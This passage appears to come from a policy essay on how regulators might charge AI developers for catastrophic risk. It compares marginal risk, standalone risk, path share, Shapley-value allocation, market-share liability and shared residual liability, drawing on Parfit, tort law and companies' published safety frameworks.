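For a single company choosing between actions, the added-risk argument is sound, provided that its estimates are right. Let R(a) be the total risk if the company takes action a while its rivals' conduct stays fixed, and let C(a) be the cost of that action, expressed in the same units. The company should make this sum as small as possible:

R(a) + C(a)

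Let R₀ be the risk that would remain if the company did not exist. It is the same whatever the company does, so subtracting it from every option leaves their ranking unchanged. The company can minimise this instead:

[R(a) − R₀] + C(a)

The part in brackets is the added risk. A company can therefore choose correctly without knowing the total risk, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate the total well.

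Subtracting R₀ is harmless when a company ranks its options. A budget, however, is a fixed limit, so the regulator has to check whether R itself is at most 1%. Subtracting R₀ can change the result because it removes risk that the budget is supposed to restrict. When all three developers in the standing example have released unguarded models, every counterfactual charge is zero, even though R is above 1%.

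A defender can reply that a budget also exists to guide decisions. If a regulator charged every developer the full 3%, it might order all of them to withdraw their models, including one whose withdrawal alone would not reduce the risk. This would burden that developer and its users with no gain in safety, which the added-risk rule is meant to prevent.

But the regulator, unlike any single developer, can act on all three models at once, which would cut the risk from 3% to zero. The argument recommends judging a decision by what it changes, so the regulator should use the 3% figure. If it considered each withdrawal separately, with the other two models still in place, it would find each one pointless and miss that together they eliminate the risk. So the principle behind added-risk accounting doesn't require a regulator to charge each developer separately for what it alone adds. Where the regulator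 can act against only one developer, it can decline to do so and still record that the budget is exceeded.

The added-risk rule does constrain developers before anyone has released a model. The first unguarded release would raise the risk from zero to 3%, so a regulator that compared this increase with the budget would block it. If every developer had to pass the same test, none could make the first unguarded release, and the total risk would stay at zero.

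That protection weakens if developers may count releases that they merely expect. Let p be the probability that at least one rival will release an unguarded model anyway. The expected added risk of a developer's own release is then

3% × (1 − p)

If p is 0.9, the result is 0.3%, well within the budget. Three developers with the same expectation would report 0.3% each, or 0.9% in all. A regulator who added these figures would allow all three releases, and the actual risk would be 3%. The 0.3% estimate may be a reasonable guide for one developer that can't influence the others, but it doesn't measure how much of the budget the three releases would use.

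The companies mostly don't claim that the total risk is acceptable. When Anthropic promised to seek regulation, it acknowledged that total risk could be unacceptable even if its own addition was small. OpenAI's marginal risk clause concerns a change in overall risk and doesn't imply that the overall level is tolerable. Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework separates added risk from total risk less clearly. The internal group that judges whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm must also consider the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, but OpenAI does not specify whether a high baseline should make the group stricter or more lenient. If it makes the group more lenient, OpenAI could find its own safeguards sufficient because a rival was reckless. OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than that rival would not apply, because it covers only adjustments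 made under the marginal risk clause.

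## The case for charging gross risk

In an online post, a critic of marginal risk gave the example of a laboratory working with viruses that could start a pandemic. Its security is so poor that there is a 1% chance each month that it will start one. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is equally careless. Nobody would accept this as a reason to leave the first laboratory's security unfixed. Gross charging applies the same reasoning to AI developers by charging each for the full risk it creates, even if others create the same risk.

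The judgement is right, but added-risk accounting leads to almost the same judgement. If the laboratories fail independently, the second still adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly risk. The two rules give clearly different results only over longer periods. Over ten years, one laboratory has a 70% chance of starting at least one pandemic, and two have a 91% chance. Each laboratory's counterfactual charge is then 21 percentage points, although its standalone risk is 70%. Neither laboratory has become safer, and most of the difference comes from choosing a longer accounting period.

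The critic allows that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that it is one when everybody's life is at risk. The critic also objects less to any one company's decision than to making the excuse normal policy, because that leaves society with a total risk it should never have accepted. A defender of added-risk accounting can agree with much of this. They disagree most when the second offender adds no risk, as in the three-developer example.

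### Wrongs that make no difference

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes such a case. Two people, X and Y, shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. If X had not fired, the victim would still have died, and the same is true of Y. Someone who judges each act only by its own effects must conclude that neither X nor Y acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. The book lists this way of judging acts as the second of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". To correct it, Parfit adds the principle that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

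Parfit still defines harm counterfactually. An act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off, so neither X nor Y individually harms the victim. They harm the victim together, and each acts wrongly as a member of the group.

The principle needs a limit on who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the three-developer example, the group consists of all three developers, even though each one's counterfactual charge is zero, because the 3% risk disappears only if all three hold back.

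This definition favors some developers over others. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will soon cause a painful death. Y knows this, and can save a different person's life by doing something that also kills the poisoned person immediately and painlessly. Parfit concludes that Y should do it. Only X belongs to the group that harms the victim, because Y would not have killed anyone if X had not used the poison.

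A developer that releases an unguarded model only because a rival has already done so resembles Y. If the rival had held back, this developer would have too, and there would be no risk, so the smallest group is the rival alone. OpenAI's clause on rivals is conditional in this way, because the company must confirm that another developer has acted before it lowers its own requirements. Under Parfit's principle, therefore, three developers who would each have released regardless act wrongly, but one that only follows may be excused, provided that following does some real good.

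Acting on a forecast of what a rival will do is harder to excuse. Suppose two developers each release an unguarded model because each expects the other to. Each would have gone ahead whatever the other actually did, so the risk would have disappeared only if both had acted differently, and both belong to the group. This could have happened under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which let the company respond to a rival that was merely "on track" to pass a threshold.

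### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit withdrew the argument four years later. He had called it a mistake to ignore what groups do, but in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, he writes that "the mistake was mine" (Parfit 1988). On his revised view, X and Y together acted wrongly, because together they could have spared the victim, but neither acted wrongly as an individual, judged by the actual facts. Whether each deserves blame depends instead on what each had reason to believe.

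If X and Y each fired without knowing about the other, both attempted murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as much as a successful murderer. If they planned the shooting together, each did wrong in agreeing to the plan, since the agreement made it likely that the other would fire. If they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit's answer depends on why they fired.

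Developers seldom have that certainty about one another. If there is a 10% chance that both rivals will end up with guarded models, a developer that keeps its own safeguards reduces the expected risk by 0.3 percentage points, which is exactly the expected risk it would add by releasing without them. Parfit's later view therefore leads back to added-risk accounting, provided the developer uses the probabilities it has reason to believe. It can't round a 90% chance of a rival's recklessness up to 100%. If safeguards were free, any chance that both rivals would have guarded models would be reason enough to keep them, but safeguards cost something, so the size of that chance matters.

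*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later chapter on acts that make no difference individually but do as a group, also rejects the 1984 principle. It argues that the intentions of the people involved determine which of these acts are permissible and also affect who is liable to pay compensation. This is an awkward basis for a gross charge, since AI companies don't intend catastrophes and a developer's good intentions don't make its model safer.

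The 1984 argument therefore supports gross charging less than it first appears to, but two parts of it survive. Even on Parfit's later view, the three developers together do wrong if together they could have avoided the risk, so a zero charge for each developer does not imply a zero charge for the group. Parfit also warns in the 1988 draft against assuming that there is a fixed quantity of blame to divide. Two people who commit a murder together do not each deserve half the blame that one would deserve alone. If a charge is meant to express responsibility in this sense, there is nothing strange about charging three developers 3% each for a single 3% risk. This supports standalone risk but not path share, which treats the total as fixed.

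### What courts do when the but-for test fails

Courts have had to decide such cases. A person who sues for an injury must normally show that they would not have suffered it but for the defendant's wrongful conduct, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). This but-for test is a yes-or-no version of the counterfactual charge and has the same weakness. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, each big enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge and burn it down. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway, so if the court applies the test strictly, the owner recovers nothing from either. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless courts also consider which conditions were sufficient.

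American courts have often dealt with this problem by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Each fire clearly was, so the test gives the right result for the house. But it does little to explain why that result is right or how large a factor has to be.

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright developed Hart and Honoré's work into a more exact test, called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome. The first fire, the dry timber of the house and the absence of anyone to put the fire out were together enough to destroy the house. Without the first fire, the rest of that set would not have been enough, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is also a cause,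 by the same reasoning applied to its own set.

Applied to AI, the NESS test favours reading "gross" as path share. Suppose an attacker uses one developer's unguarded model to build a weapon, while two equally dangerous models sit unused. The unused models are like a fire that reaches the house after it has burned down. They could have done the damage but took no part in it, so they are not causes. Only the developer whose model the attacker used is responsible for a cause of the catastrophe. Nobody knows beforehand which developer that will be, but each has some probability of being the one, and that probability is its path share. Under the test, several developers are causes of the same catastrophe only if their systems all take part in it, as the merged fires did.

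In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court extended the idea to contributions too small to cause anything alone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many businesses had policies that covered losses from cases of disease within a certain distance of their premises. Insurers argued that the government would have closed the businesses anyway because of cases elsewhere. The court rejected this and treated every case of the disease as an equally effective cause of the closures. It compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each one's push a cause. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, so its answer depended partly on what the parties had agreed to cover. Still, the ruling shows that judges can treat something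 as a cause even when the outcome would have happened without it.

### The asbestos cases

The best-known English departure from the but-for test is the House of Lords' decision in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). The case concerned three men who had worked with asbestos in several places and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. The defendant companies had wrongly exposed them to asbestos dust, but there was no scientific way to establish whose dust had caused the disease. The Court of Appeal applied the but-for test and rejected the claims. A worker exposed by employers A and B could not show that he would probably have avoided the disease but for A's conduct, or but for B's, so neither employer was liable.

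The Lords reversed this. One of the companies, British Uralite, had employed one of the men for only five or six weeks. According to *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development in the law*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the judges admitted some rough justice in making a company pay without the usual proof, but considered it the least unjust outcome. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each company's liability to a share of the damages, but Parliament soon restored liability for the full damages. Under the resulting rule, as the UK Supreme Court stated it in 2011, anyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos, and so materially increased the risk of mesothelioma, is liable for causing the disease.

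*Fairchild* supports gross charging less directly than the merged fires do, because nobody could identify which employer's dust had caused the disease or knew that each employer's dust would have been enough on its own. AI developers would be in a similar position if investigators knew that an attacker had used an AI model but could not tell whose. A strict but-for rule would then let all the developers escape liability, because each could point to the others.

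The condition that the defendant increased the risk is a larger obstacle. Each exposure to asbestos makes mesothelioma more likely, so every employer in *Fairchild* had increased the risk. In the three-developer example, the third release adds no risk, so the asbestos rule, read literally, would not cover that developer.

The rule does justify a full charge for a small addition. In *Sienkiewicz*, the company's asbestos added 18% to the worker's exposure from the general environment. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the chance that the company's asbestos was responsible is 18 out of 118, or about 15%. Ordinary proof requires more than 50%, but the courts still held the company liable for the whole disease. However, they had first established a breach of duty, whereas a gross charge covers the risk a developer poses whether or not it was at fault.

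### A framework that lost marks

Professional risk managers object to comparisons with rivals for a plainer reason. A company can't show it is within a limit if the limit depends on what its competitors do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company's safety framework on 65 criteria, drawn mainly from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the framework defines, at least in words, the maximum risk the company is willing to accept.

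Google DeepMind scored 10% on that criterion. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons, including a provision in the September 2025 version that lets the company use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions. They found no such provision in the previous version. The provision goes further than the company's comparison with rivals on security against theft, because it concerns whether to deploy a model at all.

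The provision explains only part of the low score. The company had also made its definitions of dangerous capabilities less precise, which the study counts against it on the same criterion. Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve, even though its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. It did well because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it is trying to prevent. A company can therefore do well on this criterion by stating a clear limit, whether it uses gross or added-risk accounting.

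Stelling and colleagues assess whether companies show that their safeguards keep the remaining risk below the stated limit. In that assessment, they object that the clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies tie safety standards to industry practice instead of to an absolute level of risk. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. They also report the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. That is a reason to worry about how a strict limit affects the company, but it doesn't make the company's model less dangerous.

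Some industries do use comparisons, but of a different kind. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A railway engineer who follows it compares the new system's own risk with that of a good existing system. The engineer doesn't subtract the accidents that other systems cause, and can't use the worst operator as the standard.

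### Charges that add up to too much

Standalone risks can add up to several times the true total, as in the three-developer example. This is an objection only to reading "gross" as standalone risk, because path shares add up to the total when each catastrophe happens through one developer's systems.

A supporter of standalone charges can reply that nobody has to add them up. An asbestos victim who may claim the full damages from any of three employers still collects them only once. Similarly, a regulator could compare each developer's standalone risk with the budget separately. In the three-developer example, each developer's standalone risk is 3% and the budget is 1%, so the regulator correctly finds a problem.

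But this version makes the opposite error when the risks are independent. Three developers with separate risks of 0.9% would each pass, although together they create a risk of about 2.7%. A regulator that adds standalone charges overstates the total for substitutes, while one that doesn't add them can miss an overrun by independent developers. Standalone charges measure how dangerous each developer is, but a regulator can't use them alone to check a shared budget. It can use path shares for that, but they depend on which model attackers prefer.

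### Forbidding a release that changes nothing

Suppose two of the three developers have already released unguarded models. If a regulator blocks the third model because its standalone risk is 3%, the total risk stays at 3%, and biologists and other legitimate users lose any benefit the model would have offered. A rule based on path share is less severe, but it still charges the third developer if any attackers would use its model, even though the total risk doesn't change.

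The best reply is that refusing the third release keeps open the possibility of removing the risk later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the regulator will soon get the first two models withdrawn. If it has blocked the third, their withdrawal brings the risk to zero; otherwise, the risk stays at 3% until the third is withdrawn too. Blocking the third release therefore reduces the expected later risk by up to 0.6 percentage points. An added-risk calculation based only on today's market leaves out this reduction.

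However, an advocate of added-risk accounting can also count the later withdrawal, so the reply defends the ban without showing that gross risk is the right measure. The reply also fails if one of the rivals has published its model's weights. Nobody can recall those copies, so withdrawing models has practically no chance of bringing the risk back to zero. Banning an equivalent model then gives up its benefits without improving safety.

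### Choosing the wrong safeguard

Gross charges can also lead a developer to prioritize the wrong safety improvement, and this objection applies to both readings. Suppose all three developers have unguarded models on the market, and one of them can make only one of two improvements. It can add safeguards that stop attackers from misusing its model, or it can tighten its control of the model so that the chance of the model escaping and causing a catastrophe falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. Its rivals don't share this danger of escape.

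| Improvement | Fall in standalone risk | Fall in path share | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | about 3 points | about 1 point | 0 |
| Tighter control of the model | about 0.4 points | about 0.4 points | about 0.4 points |

The safeguards against misuse reduce the developer's gross charge the most on either reading, but attackers move to the other two models, and tighter control is the only improvement that makes anyone safer.

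Parfit gives an example with the same structure. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to lift them out. Four are ready to go. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine and share the credit equally, each is credited with saving twenty lives. A fifth rescuer who went by shares would therefore choose the mine, and ten people would die needlessly. Parfit calls this reliance on shares the first mistake in moral mathematics. A developer that chooses safeguards by their effect on its path share makes the same mistake with harms instead of benefits.

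The added-risk ranking is correct for a decision about safeguards at a single moment, when the rivals' conduct is known and fixed. A supporter of gross charging can only question whether developers are often in that position. Williams and colleagues note that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards, let alone a competitor's. A developer that estimates its standalone risk can ignore its rivals, though it still has to estimate how dangerous its own model is.

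The ranking can also become outdated faster than the developer can respond to it. Suppose the developer chooses tighter control, and a year later both rivals add effective safeguards against misuse. The developer's model is now the only unguarded one, and the safeguards it did not build would reduce the total risk by the full 3 percentage points. If those safeguards take another year to build, society faces that risk for the year unless the developer withdraws the model.

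## The case for dividing the total among developers

In the three-developer example, neither the counterfactual charges nor the standalone risks add up to the true total. Path shares do, but they depend on which model attackers happen to prefer. A regulator could start from the total and divide it using a rule based only on how dangerous each group of developers would be on its own. Cooperative game theory, which studies how people might share what they produce together, offers several such rules, the best known of which is the Shapley value.

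### The Shapley value

When developers arrive one at a time, the increases in risk always add up to the total, v(N), but the amount each developer adds depends on the order. The Shapley value charges each developer the average of what it adds over every possible order. In the notation of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, developer i's charge is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! · (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S∖i)]

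Here n is the number of developers, and the sum covers every group S that includes i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the rest of S arrives before i and all other developers arrive after i. The second is what i adds to the rest of S. In the three-developer example, each developer comes first in a third of the orders. It adds 3% in those and nothing in the others, so its charge is 1%.

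Nobody thinks AI companies really arrive in random order. The better argument for the rule is that in 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

1. Efficiency: the charges add up to v(N).
2. Symmetry: two developers that add the same amount to every group pay the same.
3. Null player: a developer that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
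4. Additivity: if the total is the sum of two separate risks, each developer's charge is the sum of its charges for the two.

Counterfactual charges and standalone risks fail only the first condition. Splitting the total equally fails the third, because a company whose models are harmless pays as much as the others. Path shares can fail the second, for example when attackers all prefer one of three equally dangerous models.

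The proof that no other rule satisfies all four axioms starts by breaking the risk into components, each an amount that appears only when every member of a particular group is active. Under the null player axiom, developers outside the group are charged nothing for that component, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to split it equally. By additivity, each developer's total charge is the sum of its shares. With two interchangeable developers and a shared risk of 3%, the components are 3% for the first developer, 3% for the second and −3% for the pair, which corrects for counting the same risk twice. Each developer is charged 3% minus half of the correction, or 1.5%.

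Additivity, the least obvious axiom, rules out scaling the standalone risks down until they fit the total. Suppose two interchangeable developers share a 2% risk of misuse, and the first also has a 1% risk of losing control of its systems. If the regulator divides each danger separately, it charges the first developer 2% and the second 1%. If it instead scales the standalone risks of 3% and 2% to fit the 3% total, it charges them 1.8% and 1.2%. The second developer's charge is then 0.2 percentage points higher because of a danger it has no part in.

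Rejecting additivity isn't enough to avoid the Shapley value. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derived the same rule by replacing additivity and the null player axiom with a monotonicity condition. If a developer adds at least as much risk to every group as it did before, its charge must not fall, and if it adds no more to any group, its charge must not rise. A company that has become no more dangerous in combination with any set of rivals could reasonably insist that its charge not rise.

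### When the worst developer sets the risk

Real developers differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose that A's model alone would create a risk of 3%, B's 2% and C's 1%, and that attackers always use the most dangerous model they can get. The risk for any group is then the risk of its worst member, and the total is 3%. The counterfactual charges are 1% for A, since the risk would fall to 2% without it, and zero for B and C. For the Shapley value, there are six orders to average:

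| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| A, C, B | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| B, C, A | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| C, B, A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average (the charge) | 1.83% | 0.83% | 0.33% |

Game theorists call this the airport game. Several airlines share a runway, which has to be long enough for the largest plane and can then serve all the others at no extra cost. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found that a rule already proposed for setting landing charges produces the Shapley value of this game. Under this rule, the airlines that need a given stretch of runway split its cost equally. In the AI example, all three developers split the first percentage point of risk, A and B split the second, and A alone is assigned the third. C's share is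 therefore 0.33%, B's is 0.33% + 0.5%, and A's is 0.33% + 0.5% + 1%.

This calculation shows that a developer's charge doesn't depend on how reckless a more dangerous rival becomes. If A's risk rises from 3% to 6%, A's charge rises by the full three points and the other two developers' charges don't change. According to Thomson's 2014 survey, *Cost allocation and airport problems*, Moulin and Shenker proved in 1992 that no other rule for the airport game both has this property and treats equals equally.

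The comparison with runways fits poorly if attackers always choose the most dangerous model. A small plane uses the first stretch of runway, but nobody would attack through B's or C's model, so the path shares would be 3%, 0% and 0%. The Shapley value charges B and C for catastrophes that their systems would cause only if a more dangerous model disappeared. An advocate can answer that B's model would pose a 2% risk, twice the budget, as soon as A withdrew. That is a good reason for a regulator to watch B, but weak support for saying that B has already used 0.83 percentage points of the budget.

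Requiring the charges to add up to the total doesn't by itself lead to the Shapley value. Thomson describes many other rules that do the same, and applying some of them to A, B and C gives quite different charges:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.83% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| Scale the standalone risks down in proportion | 1.50% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| Charge equally, as far as possible without any group paying more than its own risk | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
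| Deduct the same amount from each standalone risk, but never go below zero | 2.00% | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Nucleolus, which makes the worst-treated group as well off as possible | 1.75% | 0.75% | 0.50% |

Every row adds up to 3%, so a regulator checking the total against the budget would reach the same verdict whichever row it used. But C's charge ranges from zero to 1% depending on the row. The four alternatives all fail additivity. Scaling also fails Young's condition, because if A's risk doubled to 6%, C's charge would rise from 0.5% to 0.67%, even though C adds no more to any group than before. Whether the Shapley charges are right therefore depends on how much weight these axioms deserve, and someone who cares most about keeping the largest charge small will prefer the equal split.

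### Legal responsibility and emissions

Tort law also needs shares that add up, because when a court orders several people to compensate a victim, they have to divide the bill. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to an example in which three people carelessly lean on a parked car and send it down a mountain. Any two of them would have been enough, so none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test. Under the Shapley value, each pays a third. Ferey and Dehez argue that the but-for test goes wrong because it considers only what each person adds to the full group and ignores what that person would have added to a smaller one.

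In another of their examples, three firms poison a fish pond. The fish die if the pond receives at least 75 units of a chemical, and the firms release 50, 30 and 30. Killing the fish therefore takes the first firm and at least one of the others. The first firm's share of the damage is two-thirds, and the other two have a sixth each. An AI version would have one model that can design a pathogen and two interchangeable models that can run the laboratory. If the total risk is 3%, the Shapley charges are 2%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The counterfactual charges are 3%, 0% and 0%. These happen to add up to the total, but they charge the second and third developers nothing, even though the first would be harmless without at least one of them.

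Ferey and Dehez think the first three axioms are obvious in law. They defend the fourth, additivity, with a case in which pollution destroys two fish farms. Additivity guarantees that each polluter owes the same amount whether a court settles the two losses together or separately. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* makes a similar argument for dividing compensation among firms that colluded to fix prices.

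The rule does not depend on fault, so a careful company and a negligent one pay the same if they add the same risk to every group. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, allow for fault by using weighted Shapley values, which reflect misconduct as well as causation. The regulator would then have to choose the weights, which the axioms don't determine.

Researchers also use the Shapley value to divide greenhouse gas emissions. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* (Gopalakrishnan, Granot and colleagues, 2021) uses it to divide a supply chain's emissions among its firms without double counting. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) divides an electricity network's emissions among power stations and consumers, since demand for electricity causes the stations to run. The same reasoning could justify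 assigning a share of AI risk to suppliers of computing power.

Wheatley (2025), in *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*, calculated Shapley values for the global warming caused by groups of countries, along with the equivalents of standalone risk and the counterfactual charge. The counterfactual method understated the warming from methane by about 20%. The same method misses the whole risk in the three-developer example, but a 20% gap is still large enough to matter in a negotiation over who should pay.

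### Estimating the risk for every group

In general, an analyst applying the formula needs v(S) for every possible group of developers. There are seven possible groups with three developers and 8,191 with thirteen, the number of organisations that had safety frameworks in October 2025. For the power network, a computer can work out which stations would run, and how much they would emit, for each group of stations and consumers. Wheatley could rerun a climate model in the same way. Both calculations rest on well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophe.

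As Ferey and Dehez point out, even a court observes only v(N), the harm that actually happened, and every other value is hypothetical. A regulator dividing the risk of a future catastrophe doesn't observe even that. The hypothetical worlds also differ greatly from the real one. To estimate the risk from Meta alone, an analyst has to choose whether to assume that its rivals closed yesterday or that they never existed. If they never existed, Meta would have had to develop its models without their research, and its systems might be much weaker. A counterfactual charge is easier to estimate because the analyst removes only one company from the world as it is.

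Assuming a simple structure reduces the work. If the airport game is a good description, the standalone risks determine all the other values, so thirteen estimates replace 8,191. Wheatley also reports an approximation that averages the standalone and counterfactual figures. This gives the exact Shapley value for two developers, but for the three interchangeable developers it gives 1.5% each, or 4.5% in all. The approximation therefore becomes unreliable when the overlap is large, which is when the choice of rule matters most.

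### Newcomers and mergers

In the airport game, a new airline never raises the others' Shapley charges and usually lowers them. Thomson presents this as a desirable property, because one more airline is helping to pay for the runway. It is less desirable when the charge is meant to measure how much of a risk budget a company uses, because the charge, like a path share, can fall even though no company has become safer. With six interchangeable developers, each developer's charge is 0.5% instead of 1%, and with thirty it is 0.1%.

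Complements can have the opposite problem. When only one model can design a pathogen and only one can run the laboratory, each developer is charged 1.5%. If a second, equivalent laboratory model arrives, the total stays at 3%, but the charge to the pathogen model's developer rises to 2%. The larger share makes some sense, because that model is now dangerous in combination with either of two others, but its developer did nothing to cause the increase.

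The charges also depend on what counts as one developer. If two of the three interchangeable developers merge, each of the two remaining companies is charged 1.5%. The merged firms' combined charge falls from 2% to 1.5% without any model becoming safer, and the third company's charge rises from 1% to 1.5% although it has not changed. If one of the original three instead splits in two, its combined charge rises from 1% to 1.5%. Thomson reports that airlines similarly gain by merging under the Owen value, a related rule that takes into account which planes belong to which airline.

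If a regulator responded by treating every model as a separate party, whoever owns it, a developer could change its charge by releasing one general model instead of several specialised ones. The four axioms can't resolve this, because they apply only once the list of parties is fixed.

### Dividing by market share

American courts have a simpler rule that does not require estimating the risk for every group. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a case about DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell developed cancer after being exposed to DES before birth, but could not prove which company made the pills her mother took. The court allowed manufacturers to be held liable in proportion to their market shares.

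If a company sold 20% of the pills, there was about a 20% chance that it supplied any particular mother. Over many cases, it would therefore pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Market share is in effect an estimate of path share. The estimate worked fairly well for DES because the companies sold the same drug, so one company's pills were about as dangerous as another's.

Market share can give a badly wrong estimate for AI. Suppose three developers have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market. The first two have effective safeguards, and all attackers use the third company's unguarded model, which creates a 3% risk. Dividing by market share charges the developers 1.8%, 0.9% and 0.3%, so the two careful companies are charged for nine-tenths of a risk that comes entirely from the third. Path shares and Shapley charges would both be 0%, 0% and 3%. Sales are also a poor measure of how widely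 people use an open model, since anyone can copy it without buying anything.

Market share is easy to measure, though, and a regulator may reasonably use it to divide the total risk if the models are interchangeable and attackers choose among them much as other customers do. The regulator still has to estimate that total first.

### Sharing the damage a company can't pay for

A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability does little to discourage it from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a joint-liability scheme in which the other AI companies would cover the damages that the company can't, in shares that depend on how risky each of them is. Friedman suggests approximating each company's risk with a formula based on factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from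 AI, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits uses a formula to set what each bank pays.

Suppose a catastrophe causes $500 billion of damage and the responsible company can pay only $100 billion. If there are two other companies, and the formula rates one as three times as risky as the other, they owe $300 billion and $100 billion. Unlike the Shapley value, this rule does not depend on what either company added to the catastrophe. It makes them pay because somebody has to cover the loss, and because the prospect of paying may change how they behave.

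Friedman expects companies exposed to one another's failures to monitor one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They might also set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members with better safety practices. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that competitors may cooperate in these ways.

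Each company has an incentive to monitor, but it would receive only part of the benefit. Suppose ten companies share the exposure equally, and a monitoring scheme that costs $3 million a year would cut their combined expected bill by $20 million. Each company would save $2 million, so none would pay for the scheme alone, although all ten would gain by splitting the cost. An agreement or a joint insurer could solve this, so the proposal depends on such arrangements. Friedman's evidence that they would appear comes from other industries, and rival AI companies may be reluctant to let one another inspect their most valuable systems.

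The proposed formula is a more serious weakness. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but the formula relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which are poor measures of safeguards. In the three-developer example, a company that added excellent safeguards would owe as much as an equally large rival that had none. The formula would need to include a measure of safety, which brings back the problem of estimating each company's risk.

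Sharing losses could also make companies less careful. Friedman's main protection is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before the others pay anything. Friedman doubts that this is always wise, since a bankrupt company might have been close to a safety breakthrough, and less scrupulous competitors could acquire its staff and assets. Alternatives include having the others start to pay above a fixed sum, perhaps as a loan that the responsible company must repay. Friedman also argues that any remaining carelessness would give a company's rivals more reason to monitor it.

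The scheme can cover a loss only up to what the whole industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an engineered pandemic could cost more. If the catastrophe destroys the courts or kills most of the people who could claim, nobody collects anything. Friedman acknowledges that even for smaller disasters, the scheme depends on ordinary liability law, because the other companies owe nothing until a court finds the first one liable.

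## The case for mixed rules and fixed baselines

In the three-developer example, a developer's standalone risk is 3% and its counterfactual charge is zero. Both figures are correct, but relying on the standalone risk alone could lead someone to ban a release without making anyone safer, and the counterfactual charge alone doesn't show that the total exceeds the budget. Mixed rules keep both figures, and fixed baselines prevent the counterfactual charge from shrinking each time a rival releases something dangerous.

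### Reporting both numbers

The most detailed mixed rule is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still treated it as the current version in mid-November.

Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

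Anthropic may use the added-risk argument, but doing so brings extra duties. They apply if the company finds that AI systems such as its own impose a high absolute risk industry-wide, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is relatively small. The Risk Report must then cover four more subjects:

1. How Anthropic's present and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.
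2. How these comparisons affected the risk assessment.
3. What benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier.
4. What Anthropic has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

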